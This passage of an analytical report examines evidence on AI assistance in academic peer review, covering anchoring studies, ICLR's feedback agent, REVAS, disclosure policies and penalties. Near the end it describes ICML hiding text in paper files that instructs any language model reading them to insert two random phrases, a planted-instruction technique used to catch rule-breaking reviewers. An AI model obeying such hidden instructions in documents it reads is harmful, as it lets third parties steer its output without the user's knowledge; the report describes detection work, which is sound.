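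0.24 ÷ 1.62 ≈ 0.15.

But many of those reviewers may have asked only for help with wording and never seen a rating. If a quarter of them saw one, the same gap would mean they moved about 60% of the way towards the model's rating. In the worked example from *Fighting Fire with Fire*, two assisted reviewers start to outperform three unaided ones at a weight of about 0.15, while 0.6 is far too high. It is impossible to tell from scores alone whether many reviewers moderate a model's opinion or a minority largely adopt it. GPT-4o is also several generations old, and a reviewer who defers to one of the harsher models of late 2026 would mark good papers down.

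### Papers near the acceptance line

A few tenths of a point matter only if they change decisions. To test this, Russo Latona and colleagues took papers with exactly one AI-assisted review and looked for a match for each among papers with the same number of reviews, all human, and the same scores from all but one reviewer. They chose the candidate with the most similar abstract and reviews. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted score of 8 could be paired with one whose human reviewers gave it 5, 6 and 7.

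The papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among pairs whose shared scores averaged from 5 up to 6, the acceptance rate was 73.6% for papers with only human reviews and 4.9 points higher for papers with an AI-assisted review.

The result for borderline papers is fragile. If nothing hidden distinguishes the two papers in a pair, each has a 50% chance of being the one that received the AI-assisted review. In the researchers' sensitivity analysis, the result stays statistically significant only if hidden differences keep that chance between 48% and 52%. A fashionable topic that attracts both inexperienced reviewers and sympathetic area chairs could easily push it outside that range. The researchers also divided papers into seven score bands, and only the borderline band produced a significant result (p = 0.024). If there were no effect in any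 band, the chance of at least one result that strong would still be about 16%. However, the researchers had good reason to expect an effect near the acceptance line, which makes a chance result less likely.

ICML's trial allows a rough check of the 3.1-point estimate. The share of reviews that Pangram classified as having AI wording was 21.8 percentage points higher under the permissive policy. With about 3.8 reviews per paper, that is about 0.8 more such reviews for each paper. If each one raised acceptance by 3.1 points, the acceptance rate should have been about 2.6 points higher under the permissive policy. It was 0.5 points lower, with a 95% interval of about −2.7 to 1.7. This counts against an effect as large as 3.1 points, at least in 2026 and for reviews that models mostly polished rather than drafted. An effect half that size would fit both studies.

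### Area chairs and the direction of cause

Area chairs' decisions show how an association can mislead. Sharma and colleagues estimate that up to 49% of the area chairs' written decisions at ICLR 2025 showed substantial signs of a language model. Among papers with the same average score, reviewer disagreement and research area, those with AI-assisted write-ups had higher odds of acceptance. If a paper without an AI-assisted write-up had a 50% chance of acceptance, a comparable paper with one would have about a 55% chance.

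When the researchers gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers and asked for a decision, it accepted 44, while ICLR had accepted 107. Area chairs who deferred to that model would have rejected more papers, which suggests that AI advice did not lead them to accept papers. One explanation the researchers offer is that chairs use a model to write up acceptances, which mainly requires summarising the reviews, and write rejections themselves because authors need detailed reasons. In that case, the decision would come first and lead to the use of the model. Another possibility is that more lenient chairs like the tools more.

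The same caution applies to reviewers. A reviewer who has already decided that a paper is acceptable but has little to say about it may ask a model to fill in the review form. A detector would then flag a generous review as AI-assisted, even though the model had not affected the score.

### Ratings that reward length

AI assistance could also improve a reviewer's judgement, as supporters of AI drafts expect. They can most directly cite Livaudais and Iourovitski's study, in which raters preferred reviews by people and models together to reviews by either alone. Adding a person raised GPT-4's rating by 0.8 points out of 5, Symby's by 0.4, and Claude Sonnet 3's by only 0.1, from 3.4 to 3.5.

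Sixty people wrote the human and combined reviews, about 15 for each of the four arrangements that involved a person if the researchers divided them evenly. The participants were a convenience sample. The analysis treated reviews of the same manuscript as independent, which tends to make differences look more certain than they are. The study ran from July to September 2024, so its models are now several generations old. The researchers' company was not selling the version of Symby they tested, but it was developing related technology that it might sell.

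Participants' beliefs about AI use mattered about as much as actual use. Raters who knew that AI might be involved gave an average rating of 3.0, compared with 3.7 from those who did not. That 0.7-point difference is larger than the 0.6-point difference between reviews by people alone and reviews by people with GPT-4. Reviewers who had heard that AI might augment their reviews also produced better-rated work than those who hadn't (3.6 against 3.2), whether or not any AI was involved, possibly because they tried harder.

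Raters also tend to mistake length for quality. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) padded ten reviews with unnecessary explanation, raising the average length from 268 to 755 words. They randomly assigned 458 evaluators to read either an original or a padded version. Kim and colleagues report that evaluators rated the padded reviews higher.

In the simulation by Saha and colleagues, models expanded reviewers' key points into reviews about four times as long. A reviewer who submits the expanded version could get a better rating than one who submits the notes, without making any additional valid criticisms. Ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether an AI draft has improved a reviewer's judgement.

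Length may explain much of the small rise in area chairs' ratings of reviews at ICML. Each extra 1,000 characters was associated with a rating 0.20 points higher, so the 250 characters that the permissive policy added would account for 0.05 of the 0.08-point rise. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for length themselves, the rise fell to 0.04 points. They treat this analysis as exploratory because longer reviews may contain more substance. They also warn that a review produced with a model may look better without being more accurate.

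### Anchoring on a first opinion

A randomised trial has tested whether reviewers anchor on their own earlier scores, but it did not test anchoring on an AI draft. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) recruited 108 computer science researchers and asked each to review a paper invented for the study.

The paper's main result appeared in an animated graph. The control group saw the full animation, in which the proposed method raised a measure from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other group saw a single frozen frame, which showed a rise only to 2.23. After this second group submitted their reviews, the researchers told them that a technical fault had stopped the animation, showed them the working version and let them revise their scores. This explanation gave participants no reason to penalise the authors for a mistake. If people anchor,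 the revised scores should stay below those of the control group.

Liu and colleagues measured the gap as the chance that a randomly chosen control score was higher than a randomly chosen score from the other group, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means no difference. Before the correction, this chance was 0.64 for the paper's evaluation section, which contained the graph, and 0.59 for the overall score. After the correction, the values were 0.49 and 0.50, so the researchers found no significant evidence of anchoring.

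The trial was too small to exclude moderate anchoring. If the two groups were about equal in size, each figure has a margin of error of roughly ±0.11. The result for the evaluation section rules out participants sticking entirely to their first scores, which would have left the figure at 0.64, but they may have made only half the adjustment they should have. For the overall score, even a complete failure to adjust would fall within the margin of error.

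Anchoring is probably more likely with an AI draft than in this experiment. Participants learned that their first opinion rested on a broken graph and saw clear evidence of the correct result, whereas a reviewer with a misleading draft gets no such correction. The draft also gives reasons for its verdict, which the reviewer may still find persuasive after forgetting where they came from.

Experiments on how reviewers respond to other people's opinions are somewhat more relevant, but their results differ. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Teplitskiy and colleagues in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores attributed to other, fictitious reviewers. They also cite a randomised trial at ICML in which Stelmakh and colleagues looked for herding in reviewers' discussions and found none. In both studies, the reviewers had already formed their own opinions, unlike a reviewer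 who opens an AI draft before reading the paper.

### When the draft is wrong

The most direct test would be to plant errors in AI drafts and count how many the reviewers keep. A limited search of preprints found no study that had done this, and none that had tested whether reviewers anchor on an AI review. The students in the FactReview experiment checked real machine findings, with no planted errors.

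Such a study could be small. Researchers could give one group of reviewers a paper with a serious flaw and an AI draft that doesn't mention it, and give another group the paper alone. If 60% of reviewers find the flaw unaided and only 30% find it after reading the draft, a trial with about 40 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could also add a few false criticisms to the draft to measure how often reviewers accept them. The hard part would be recruiting specialists and getting them to care as much as they would about a real submission.

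Until someone runs that trial, medicine has the closest evidence. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues bears on the flaws that a draft leaves out. The medical students' detection rate fell from 51% without alerts to 22% when the software flagged the wrong drug, a loss of more than half. Suppose a reviewer who would otherwise find 60% of the flaws a model missed suffered the same proportional loss. They would find 26% of them, and the reviewer and model together would miss

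0.30 × (1 − 0.26) ≈ 0.22, or 22%,

of all flaws, compared with 12% if the reviewer had worked independently.

That figure shows how much could be at stake, but it doesn't predict what will happen in peer review. Reading a mammogram or writing a prescription takes minutes, whereas a reviewer can spend days on a paper. Many researchers also already expect language models to make mistakes, and Lyell and colleagues studied students, who had less experience than most reviewers. On the other hand, the students could look up the correct answer with one click. A reviewer who doubts a draft's comment on novelty may have to search through years of papers, and may never find out whether the comment was right. The medical trials are good evidence that wrong advice can mislead people with expertise, but much weaker evidence of how often it misleads reviewers.

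NeurIPS designed an experiment for 2026 that is closer to how reviewers work. For each paper, it randomly assigns participating reviewers to review without a model, to use one freely inside OpenReview, or to use one with structured guidance. A reviewer with several papers can therefore work under different conditions, which helps separate the effect of the model from the reviewer's usual leniency. The conference also planned to log everything reviewers type and the model returns, alongside the finished review.

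Those logs could show whether reviewers' scores moved towards the model's opinion, but NeurIPS announced no plan to plant errors in the model's output. The results would also cover only reviewers and authors who agreed to take part, and people in the unassisted condition could still open a chatbot in another window. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing the condition, which prevents them from favouring or penalising AI use, but they could still give longer reviews higher marks.

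## When the reviewer writes first and the model comments

A conference worried about anchoring can have reviewers read the paper and write their reviews before a language model comments. The model then points out vague, mistaken or rude passages, and the reviewer decides whether to change them. Some journal reviewers already work in roughly this order. Among the AI users in IOP Publishing's survey, the most common practice was to put a completed review into a tool to improve its flow and grammar.

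### The argument for comments instead of drafts

Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Position on LLM-Assisted Peer Review*, start from the shortage of experienced reviewers. The junior researchers who review in their place may repeat an AI draft's misunderstandings without noticing them. If the model only comments on a finished review, the person still does the evaluation, and the model does what it is better at, such as finding unclear reasoning and criticisms given without justification.

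Their proposed system would check reviews against five principles: fidelity to what the paper reports, clarity, fairness, proportionality (serious criticism only for serious flaws) and constructiveness. If a reviewer wrote that the experiments were insufficient, the system would flag that the paper uses ImageNet, a standard image dataset, and prompt the reviewer to say which other benchmark is necessary and why. Yun and colleagues also want to use models to train reviewers, who would assess sample reviews, repair flawed ones and then write a complete practice review. They warn that without such training, reviewers may accept poor suggestions uncritically.

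The proposal answers worries about automation bias by saying that reviewers may ignore the comments, and that the model checks how a judgement is expressed, not its substance. Neither answer is strong. Reviewers who edit an AI draft are also free to reject any of it, and they can still over-rely on it. And a model can't check fidelity without deciding whether the reviewer read the paper correctly, or proportionality without deciding how much a flaw matters. Area chairs would also see the comments, so some reviewers may feel pressure to follow them. The better defence is that reviewers write their reviews before they see the model's comments.

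### Why the order should reduce anchoring

A reviewer who writes first forms a view of the paper without a model's influence and searches for flaws without a list of places to look. Experiments outside peer review suggest that this makes later advice less influential. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants made an estimate after seeing an anchor either before or after background information. The average estimate was 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first and 68% when it came after the information, so the late anchor still had some influence.

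Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the effect of order on 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw an AI tool's predictions alongside the image, and others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. The second group agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, and rarely revised a diagnosis after seeing the AI's predictions. They took no longer, but they found the AI less useful. Anchoring was minimal for life-threatening findings, which is mildly encouraging if reviewers treat a fatal flaw in a paper with similar care.

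Because the AI in that study was more accurate than the radiologists, resisting its advice made them less accurate. Deciding first weakens the influence of good advice as well as bad, and it can also attach people to their first opinion. Liu and colleagues cite figures from NeurIPS 2016, where only 9.8% of reviews changed in score after the authors replied. Many of those replies may have given the reviewer no reason to change the score.

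The benefit of starting alone also depends on having enough time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people read conflicting documents and write an essay justifying a decision. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot in the first third of that time, in the last third, throughout or never. Those who began without the chatbot wrote better essays than those who began with it when they had 30 minutes, but worse ones when they had 10. A reviewer with five papers due in a week may be closer to the 10-minute condition.

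A reviewer who drafts first can still be swayed by the model's comments, especially when hurried. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found that participants shifted their assessments towards the advice whether or not doing so improved them, and that they shifted further under time pressure.

### How ICLR's feedback agent worked

ICLR tried this order on a large scale in 2025. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, describe the system, the Review Feedback Agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from June 2024. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system took the text of the paper and the review, without the scores, through five steps:

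1. Two copies of the model, called actors, separately looked for three problems: vague or unjustified criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks.
2. An aggregator merged the two lists and removed duplicates.
3. A critic checked quotations and factual claims against the paper and deleted petty or superficial suggestions.
4. A formatter paired each remaining suggestion with the comment it concerned.
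5. Four reliability tests confirmed that the feedback proposed a change instead of praising the reviewer, addressed the reviewer and not the authors, added something to the original comment, and had the right format.

If the feedback failed a test, the system started again, and after a second failure it sent nothing. Each review took about a minute and cost around 50 cents.

Zou (2024) announced in advance, in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback*, that the agent would not write or edit reviews and that its feedback would play no part in decisions. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the feedback. The prompts prohibited comments on scores, and allowed the agent to challenge a reviewer's reading of the paper only if it was certain and could quote the relevant passage. As a result, the agent rarely raised misunderstandings, and most of its feedback concerned vagueness.

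Thakkar and colleagues intended the agent to improve the reviewer's existing ideas without suggesting new ones, but their own examples show how hard that is. One reviewer had complained that a paper tested its method only on classification. The agent offered two sample questions about other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word.

Another reviewer had asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. When the agent pointed to results for Llama 2, the reviewer replaced the mistaken question with a new one about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. A third reviewer responded more as the designers had hoped. When the agent asked why an assumption in some theorems was a problem, the reviewer cited two earlier papers that went beyond it.

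### What the randomised comparison found

Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided ICLR's papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. In the feedback group, 18,946 reviews received suggestions and 2,692 were good enough to need none. For the other 829, the system's output failed the reliability tests.

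The table compares everyone assigned to each group. For acceptance, it compares papers that had no reviews in the feedback group with papers that had at least one.

| Outcome | Control | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Words added to the review before authors saw it | 7 | 21 |
| Length of the authors' reply, in words | 807 | 855 |
| Length of the reviewer's answer, in words | 110 | 116 |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

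The differences in length are statistically significant, and because assignment was random, the feedback probably caused them. Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer replies as evidence of more engaged discussion. The longer replies may also reflect extra work for authors, since 48 more words per review comes to nearly 200 for a paper with four reviewers. The trial didn't measure whether the discussions were better.

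In the best-known result, 26.6% of reviewers who received feedback updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect because the 26.6% excludes reviews that needed no feedback. If between 0% and 9.4% of the 3,521 reviews without feedback were updated, the rate for the whole feedback group was 22.4% to 23.9%. The agent therefore raised the share of updated reviews by about 13 to 14.5 percentage points, to more than double the control rate.

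Scores changed little. Reviewers who received feedback were slightly more likely to edit at least one score before authors saw the reviews (8.1% against 7.5%), but the average change in score did not differ significantly between the groups. The difference in acceptance rates was not significant either. With three equal groups of papers, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points, so a modest rise remains possible.

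### What reviewers who updated can and can't show

The other widely quoted results concern the 5,031 reviewers who received feedback and chose to update their reviews. These reviewers tended to have submitted early and were perhaps already more conscientious. Their reviews grew by an average of 80 words, compared with 2 words for recipients who did not update.

Reviewers in the control group who revised their reviews must have added a lot of text too. If those who did not revise added 2.1 words on average, as in the feedback group, then the 9.4% who did revise added about

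(7.0 − 0.906 × 2.1) ÷ 0.094 ≈ 54 words.

Revising a review seems to lengthen it considerably with or without a model's help. The agent's main effect was to get more people to revise.

Reviewers who updated their reviews adopted an estimated 12,222 suggestions, about two-thirds of those they received. The estimate is based on labels from Claude Sonnet 3.5, which matched human labels on 92% of 222 test items. The advice changed the text of the reviews, but nobody checked whether the revised criticisms were more accurate.

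In blinded ratings, two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Zou and Thakkar, in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, present this as an improvement in 89% of cases. But the sample contained only updated reviews whose reviewers had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. The revised versions were also probably longer, and raters tend to favour length. The result is good evidence that adopting most of the suggestions made a review read better. Measuring the feedback's effect on the average review would have required comparing random samples from the two groups.

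### How reviewers experienced the feedback

Chen and colleagues surveyed 51 reviewers who had received the feedback and interviewed nine of them. They recruited volunteers through mailing lists, social media and flyers at the conference. Most of the reviewers surveyed were early in their careers, and 45 were men. The reviewers rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
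|---|---|
| I considered revising my review | 4.59 |
| The feedback was relevant | 4.51 |
| I would use such a tool again | 4.49 |
| The feedback was inappropriate | 4.39 |
| The feedback was useful | 4.24 |
| It was actionable | 4.22 |
| It improved my performance | 4.22 |
| It made me feel less ownership | 3.94 |
| It was constructive | 3.88 |
| It made me feel less accountable | 3.63 |

Only the top three average ratings differ significantly from the neutral score of 4. The ratings were lukewarm even though the group was fairly receptive, with 56.9% saying they had edited their reviews, more than twice the rate in the trial.

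Nineteen participants described their edits. Most often, they added explanations or examples, clarified the wording, or gave the authors more concrete advice. One mentioned "Some language changes, but not my decisions". In interviews, reviewers also said the tool made them more polite and prompted them to reconsider what they had written.

Reviewers resisted suggestions that seemed generic or redundant, and some resented receiving any. One had told the authors to add an experiment and explained why it was needed. The tool then suggested asking why they hadn't already done it. "It's like a critic", the reviewer complained, adding that the review was already finished. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, possibly because they were more confident or because their reviews needed less work. Chen and colleagues tested several background factors and only experience was significant,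 so the result could also be due to chance.

On average, participants did not report feeling less responsible for their reviews. The 95% interval for the accountability rating runs from about 3.2 to 4.1, which makes a large average loss unlikely among similar participants. This result is plausible for a tool that comments on text the reviewer has already written, but it is weak evidence of how people feel when they submit an AI draft.

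Several interviewees thought the tool had improved their reviews but still didn't consider it useful. It mostly helped with expression, while the hard part for them was understanding the paper and judging its contribution. They wanted summaries, searches for related work and explanations of unfamiliar fields. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend offering some support earlier, during reading and drafting. Reviewers would probably value that more, but it would weaken the protection that writing first provides, because they would again see a model's account of the paper before forming their own.

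### REVAS at ACL Rolling Review

ACL Rolling Review has since adopted a more limited version of the idea. Its *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) introduces REVAS, a tool from the Technical University of Darmstadt and MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi. Reviewers who want feedback paste in the weaknesses section of their draft before submitting the review. REVAS suggests no criticisms or scores and has no role in decisions. Reviewers can disclose that they used it on the review form, and authors can see the disclosure.

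The version of REVAS that reviewers tried in March 2026 checked whether comments were actionable, specific, verifiable and helpful. In May, its developers added checks for ten kinds of criticism that ACL Rolling Review discourages, such as dismissing a method for being simple. The REVAS website now lists thirteen of these checks and a rating for tone. In its worked example, a reviewer first calls the related work "incomplete" and the evaluation unconvincing. After feedback, the reviewer names the missing line of research and asks for significance tests on a gain of 0.4 points. The reviewer has to know or find those details, because the tool only prompts for them.

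In March, REVAS flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews. The reviewers then edited their text, and the scores improved. Because REVAS also did the scoring, this mainly shows that people can satisfy the tool's criteria after reading its advice. There was also no control group, and some reviewers would have revised anyway. ACL Rolling Review acknowledges that it needs a wider evaluation, and it planned to examine whether use of the tool in May affected authors' complaints about reviews. No results from that cycle appear to be public yet.

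The tool is also limited by what it reads. The March criteria match those of RevUtil, a set of 1,430 annotated review comments by Sadallah and colleagues. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) explains that RevUtil's scorer receives the comment but not the paper. "Grounding" means that the comment points to a place in the manuscript, and "verifiability" means that it gives reasons. A comment could therefore score well if it says that the main results table omits a named baseline and explains why the baseline matters, even if the baseline is in the appendix. ICLR's agent had the paper and might have caught that mistake. REVAS now has a beta feature that lets reviewers attach the paper for verification, which could help catch such mistakes.

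### Healthy judgement or indifference

ICLR's reviewers adopted only 17.5% of the 69,836 suggestions they received. A supporter could say that they kept control and used only the advice worth having. The pattern of adoption makes that hard to believe as a full explanation. If every suggestion had had the same 17.5% chance of adoption, then with an average of 3.7 suggestions per review, the share of reviewers adopting at least one would have been about

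1 − 0.825^3.7 ≈ 0.51.

The actual share was 23.6%. Most recipients adopted nothing, while those who updated their reviews took about two-thirds of the suggestions they received. Reviewers seem to have largely accepted or dismissed the feedback as a whole. This may be partly because some reviews received better suggestions than others, but the timing also suggests a lack of time or interest. Most reviews arrived two or three days before the deadline, and reviewers who submitted earlier were more likely to revise.

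Reviewers' indifference to this feedback may not have done much harm, since several interviewees found the suggestions trivial and the agent mostly asked for more detail. Whether reviewers chose well depends on how many suggestions were worth adopting, which nobody measured. If a fifth were, reviewers could have chosen almost perfectly, but if half were, they passed over at least 65% of the good ones. Researchers could measure this by having experts rate a sample of suggestions without knowing which ones reviewers had adopted.

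Even when the review comes before the model's comments, the reviewer may also not have written it. Shen and Wang's detector flagged a fifth of ICLR 2025 reviews as AI-generated, so the agent may often have been commenting on another model's text. ICLR's 2027 rule that no AI tool may write the initial assessment is meant to prevent this.

### What the method gives up

A model's comments on a finished review save the reviewer little time. The reviewer still has to read the paper, work out the criticisms and write them up, and then has to consider the model's suggestions as well. A venue with too few reviewers would still have to commission just as many reviews. Any time saved would come later, for example if clearer criticism prevented misunderstandings with authors.

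The larger sacrifice is the model's ability to find flaws. In the earlier two-checker example, a reviewer working alone misses 40% of a paper's flaws and a model misses 30%. Feedback on wording leaves the reviewer's 40% where it was. A venue could instead show reviewers a list of possible flaws after they had written their own reviews. If the reviewer adopted a share *a* of the valid new points on the list, the two together would miss

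0.40 × (1 − 0.70 × a).

Adopting every valid point would cut the share missed to 12%. If the reviewer adopted 17.5% of them, the rate at which ICLR's reviewers took suggestions, the share would be 35%, worse than the 30% missed by someone who accepts all the model's valid points and looks for nothing else. The reviewer would have to adopt at least 36% of the valid new points to miss less than 30%.

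Reviewers would probably take a newly discovered error more seriously than a request for detail. If they adopted new points at the same 84.6% rate as the students in the FactReview experiment, they and the model would together miss about 16% of the flaws. But those students knew their task was to check, whereas ICLR's reviewers received an optional message after they thought they had finished.

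## Which safeguards keep the reviewer engaged

In 2025, most ICLR reviewers ignored the comments a model sent them, so an optional tool is a weak way to keep reviewers engaged. Venues have since tried firmer measures. Some change the task to make the reviewer think, for instance by withholding the model's output until the reviewer has written something. Others only record how reviewers used a model or punish those who broke a rule, but reviewers can fill in a disclosure form or avoid a penalty without thinking any harder about the paper.

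### What "human in the loop" leaves open

Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* that saying "human in the loop" is not enough. A person's involvement protects authors only if the conference is clear about what the system produces, who sees it, what they should do with it, and what happens when they disagree with it. CHI's own tools check that submissions are complete, match papers to reviewers, and flag papers that chairs might reject without review. None of them drafts reviews, and people make every decision about acceptance.

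These questions are hard to answer when a reviewer generates the AI draft in a personal account, because the chairs can't see what the model wrote or whether the reviewer disagreed with any of it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) similarly argues that having a person oversee an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with some independence, doesn't ensure reliable oversight. It adds that companies that tell users to "double-check" an agent's work give them almost no means of doing so. ICML's rules likewise made reviewers responsible for every word of a review, but the conference provided no tool for checking a model's claims.

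CHI's questions help a venue design safeguards, but they aren't evidence that any particular safeguard works. The organisers plan to report on their tools after the conference.

### Answering before the machine does

An interface can require people to commit to an answer before it shows them the AI's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and prompts analysis. Long before AI, doctors used checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for the same purpose.

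In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to reduce over-reliance on AI advice. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. Some participants saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds, or had to click a button to see the suggestion. Together, these three designs reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. Because the main result pools them, it is only indirect evidence for having people answer first.

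Participants in the study also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the designs helped most with people who enjoy effortful thinking. A conference that adopted them might therefore annoy its reviewers and do least for the reviewers it worries about. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, warns that too much friction can overload people and make them perform worse.

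Evidence from other settings is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. It also cites a study in which people were better at judging claims when the AI phrased its assessment as a question.

Requiring people to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's did poorly in the most relevant recent trial. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students on classifying heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy was 90% in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half the participants had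 to give their own classification before seeing the AI's.

Participants' final answers fell from 81% correct in the first block to 58% in the last, and answering before seeing the AI's answer gave no overall benefit. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so those who answered first ended up agreeing with it on the other 48% of recordings. Their first answers had not become less accurate during the experiment, so they were abandoning correct judgements.

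With 24 people in each group, the 95% interval for that 12.5-point gap runs from about −2 to 27 points, so answering first may have done no harm. The last block was also artificial, because the researchers paired each sound with the image of a different recording. But the trial does not support the idea that recording an opinion first protects people from bad advice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants lost confidence in themselves faster than trust in the AI. Only 12.5% mentioned the AI's decline without prompting.

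The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, rarely revised a diagnosis once they had recorded it. Reviewing also differs from both tasks. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most research on over-reliance has used multiple-choice questions with right and wrong answers. A list of possible flaws mostly adds points the reviewer hadn't considered and seldom contradicts the reviewer outright. An earlier verdict is little help in judging those new points.

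For new points, showing the evidence may matter more than the order. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* summarises a study in which explanations made people trust right and wrong suggestions alike, while sources helped them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. In a review, the equivalent would be a page reference for each criticism. A rule that reviewers must give their own answer first also fails if they give a token answer, since typing "seems fine, 3" to open the next screen satisfies the rule.

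### ICLR's demand for the original assessment

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, which applies to the 2027 conference, requires reviewers to disclose any use of AI tools. If a model generated or edited any part of the review, they must also submit their original, self-written assessment and their complete exchanges with the model. The same rule covers the meta-reviews in which area chairs sum up a paper's reviews.

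Authors don't see the original assessment, but senior area chairs and programme chairs may use it to check the quality and integrity of reviewing. If AI wrote the assessment, or the final review differs substantially from it, ICLR can reject all the reviewer's own papers or restrict future submissions. The policy also suggests skipping the model and submitting the original text as a simpler option.

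This requires reviewers to form some view of their own and lets chairs see which criticisms came from a model and which of those the reviewer kept.

The published rule doesn't establish whether the reviewer wrote the assessment before seeing any model output. Someone who reads a model's list of weaknesses and then writes an "original" view technically meets the requirement, but the model has already influenced them. A review form that locked the first version before showing any model output would be better evidence of independence, though only for a model the conference ran itself.

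Reading the records also takes a lot of time. If chairs spent five minutes comparing two versions of every ICLR 2026 review in which Pangram found some AI involvement, they would need over 3,000 hours. They will probably read the records only when someone complains.

ICLR has not published an evaluation of the rule, and the first indirect evidence isn't encouraging. Gusev found that overlapping criticisms rose sharply in 2027, when the rule applied. The models had also changed, so the overlap might have risen even more without the rule.

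### Disclosure without an assessment

A venue can also ask only for disclosure. Kim and colleagues suggest a form on which a reviewer might report, for example, that they used a model to help check whether Theorem 2 was correct and asked it several follow-up questions. An area chair could then ask another reviewer to look at that proof. The chair would learn much less from a tick-box for "AI used", because a reviewer would tick it whether the model had corrected a comma or drafted the whole review.

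Disclosure depends on honesty, and people have less reason to be honest if they expect a penalty or a loss of respect. At ICML, Pangram found AI wording in far more reviews written under the ban than reviewers' anonymous answers could explain. Kim and colleagues therefore want conferences to accept more uses of AI without stigma. That would probably improve disclosure records, but it wouldn't by itself make reviewers check a model's claims.

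### The NeurIPS experiment

The 2026 NeurIPS experiment compares reviewing without a model, open-ended use and guided use, so it could show whether guidance from a conference helps. The conference collects logged exchanges, area chairs' blind assessments and survey answers, and replaces names with random codes.

Comparing the first two conditions measures the effect of offering a model, and comparing the last two measures the effect of the guidance. The announcement doesn't describe the guidance, which might require reviewers to state their own view first or only suggest useful prompts. A good result for the third condition would be hard to apply elsewhere until NeurIPS publishes the details.

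Using the model is optional for reviewers in the second and third conditions. If half of them used it and their scores moved by 0.4 points as a result, the average difference from the unassisted condition would be only 0.2 points. The logs will record who used it, but those reviewers may differ from the ones who chose not to. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

### ICML's penalties

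ICML's main enforcement effort in 2026 targeted broken promises more than careless reading. The organisers hid text in the paper files that told a language model to include two phrases in its output. They chose the phrases at random for each paper from a list of about 170,000, so a review written without a model would almost never contain both. A person examined every flagged review.

Shah and colleagues report that the check flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, all of whom had agreed to work without language models. ICML deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had broken the rule in more than half of their reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting a paper. ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions.

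The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), by Rao, Kumar and colleagues, and its main strength is its control of false accusations. It limits the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of wrongly flagging even one review in the whole set. ICML calculated this at 0.0001, or one in 10,000, across roughly 53,000 reviews. A detector that wrongly flagged one review in 10,000 would be expected to produce about five false accusations in the same set:

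53,000 × 0.0001 = 5.3.

The guarantee also holds whatever the reviewer's writing style, so people whose English happens to resemble a chatbot's run no extra risk.

Shah and colleagues describe the check as likely to catch only some of the most careless uses of a model. About 11,300 reviewers worked under the ban. If 22.5% of those the check did not flag had used a model, as the survey suggests, then roughly 2,900 broke the rule and ICML caught about one in six. Many of the reviewers it missed probably only polished their wording or asked for an explanation.

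This kind of penalty doesn't distinguish engaged reviewers from disengaged ones. A careful reviewer who had a model write up their notes could lose their own paper, just like someone who never read the submission. ICML said it was not judging the reviews' quality or the reviewers' intentions. Co-authors also lost papers, and area chairs had to find replacement reviewers. The threat may have discouraged some reviewers from delegating their work, but ICML's trial can't separate the threat's effect from the ban's.

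### Objections to hidden instructions

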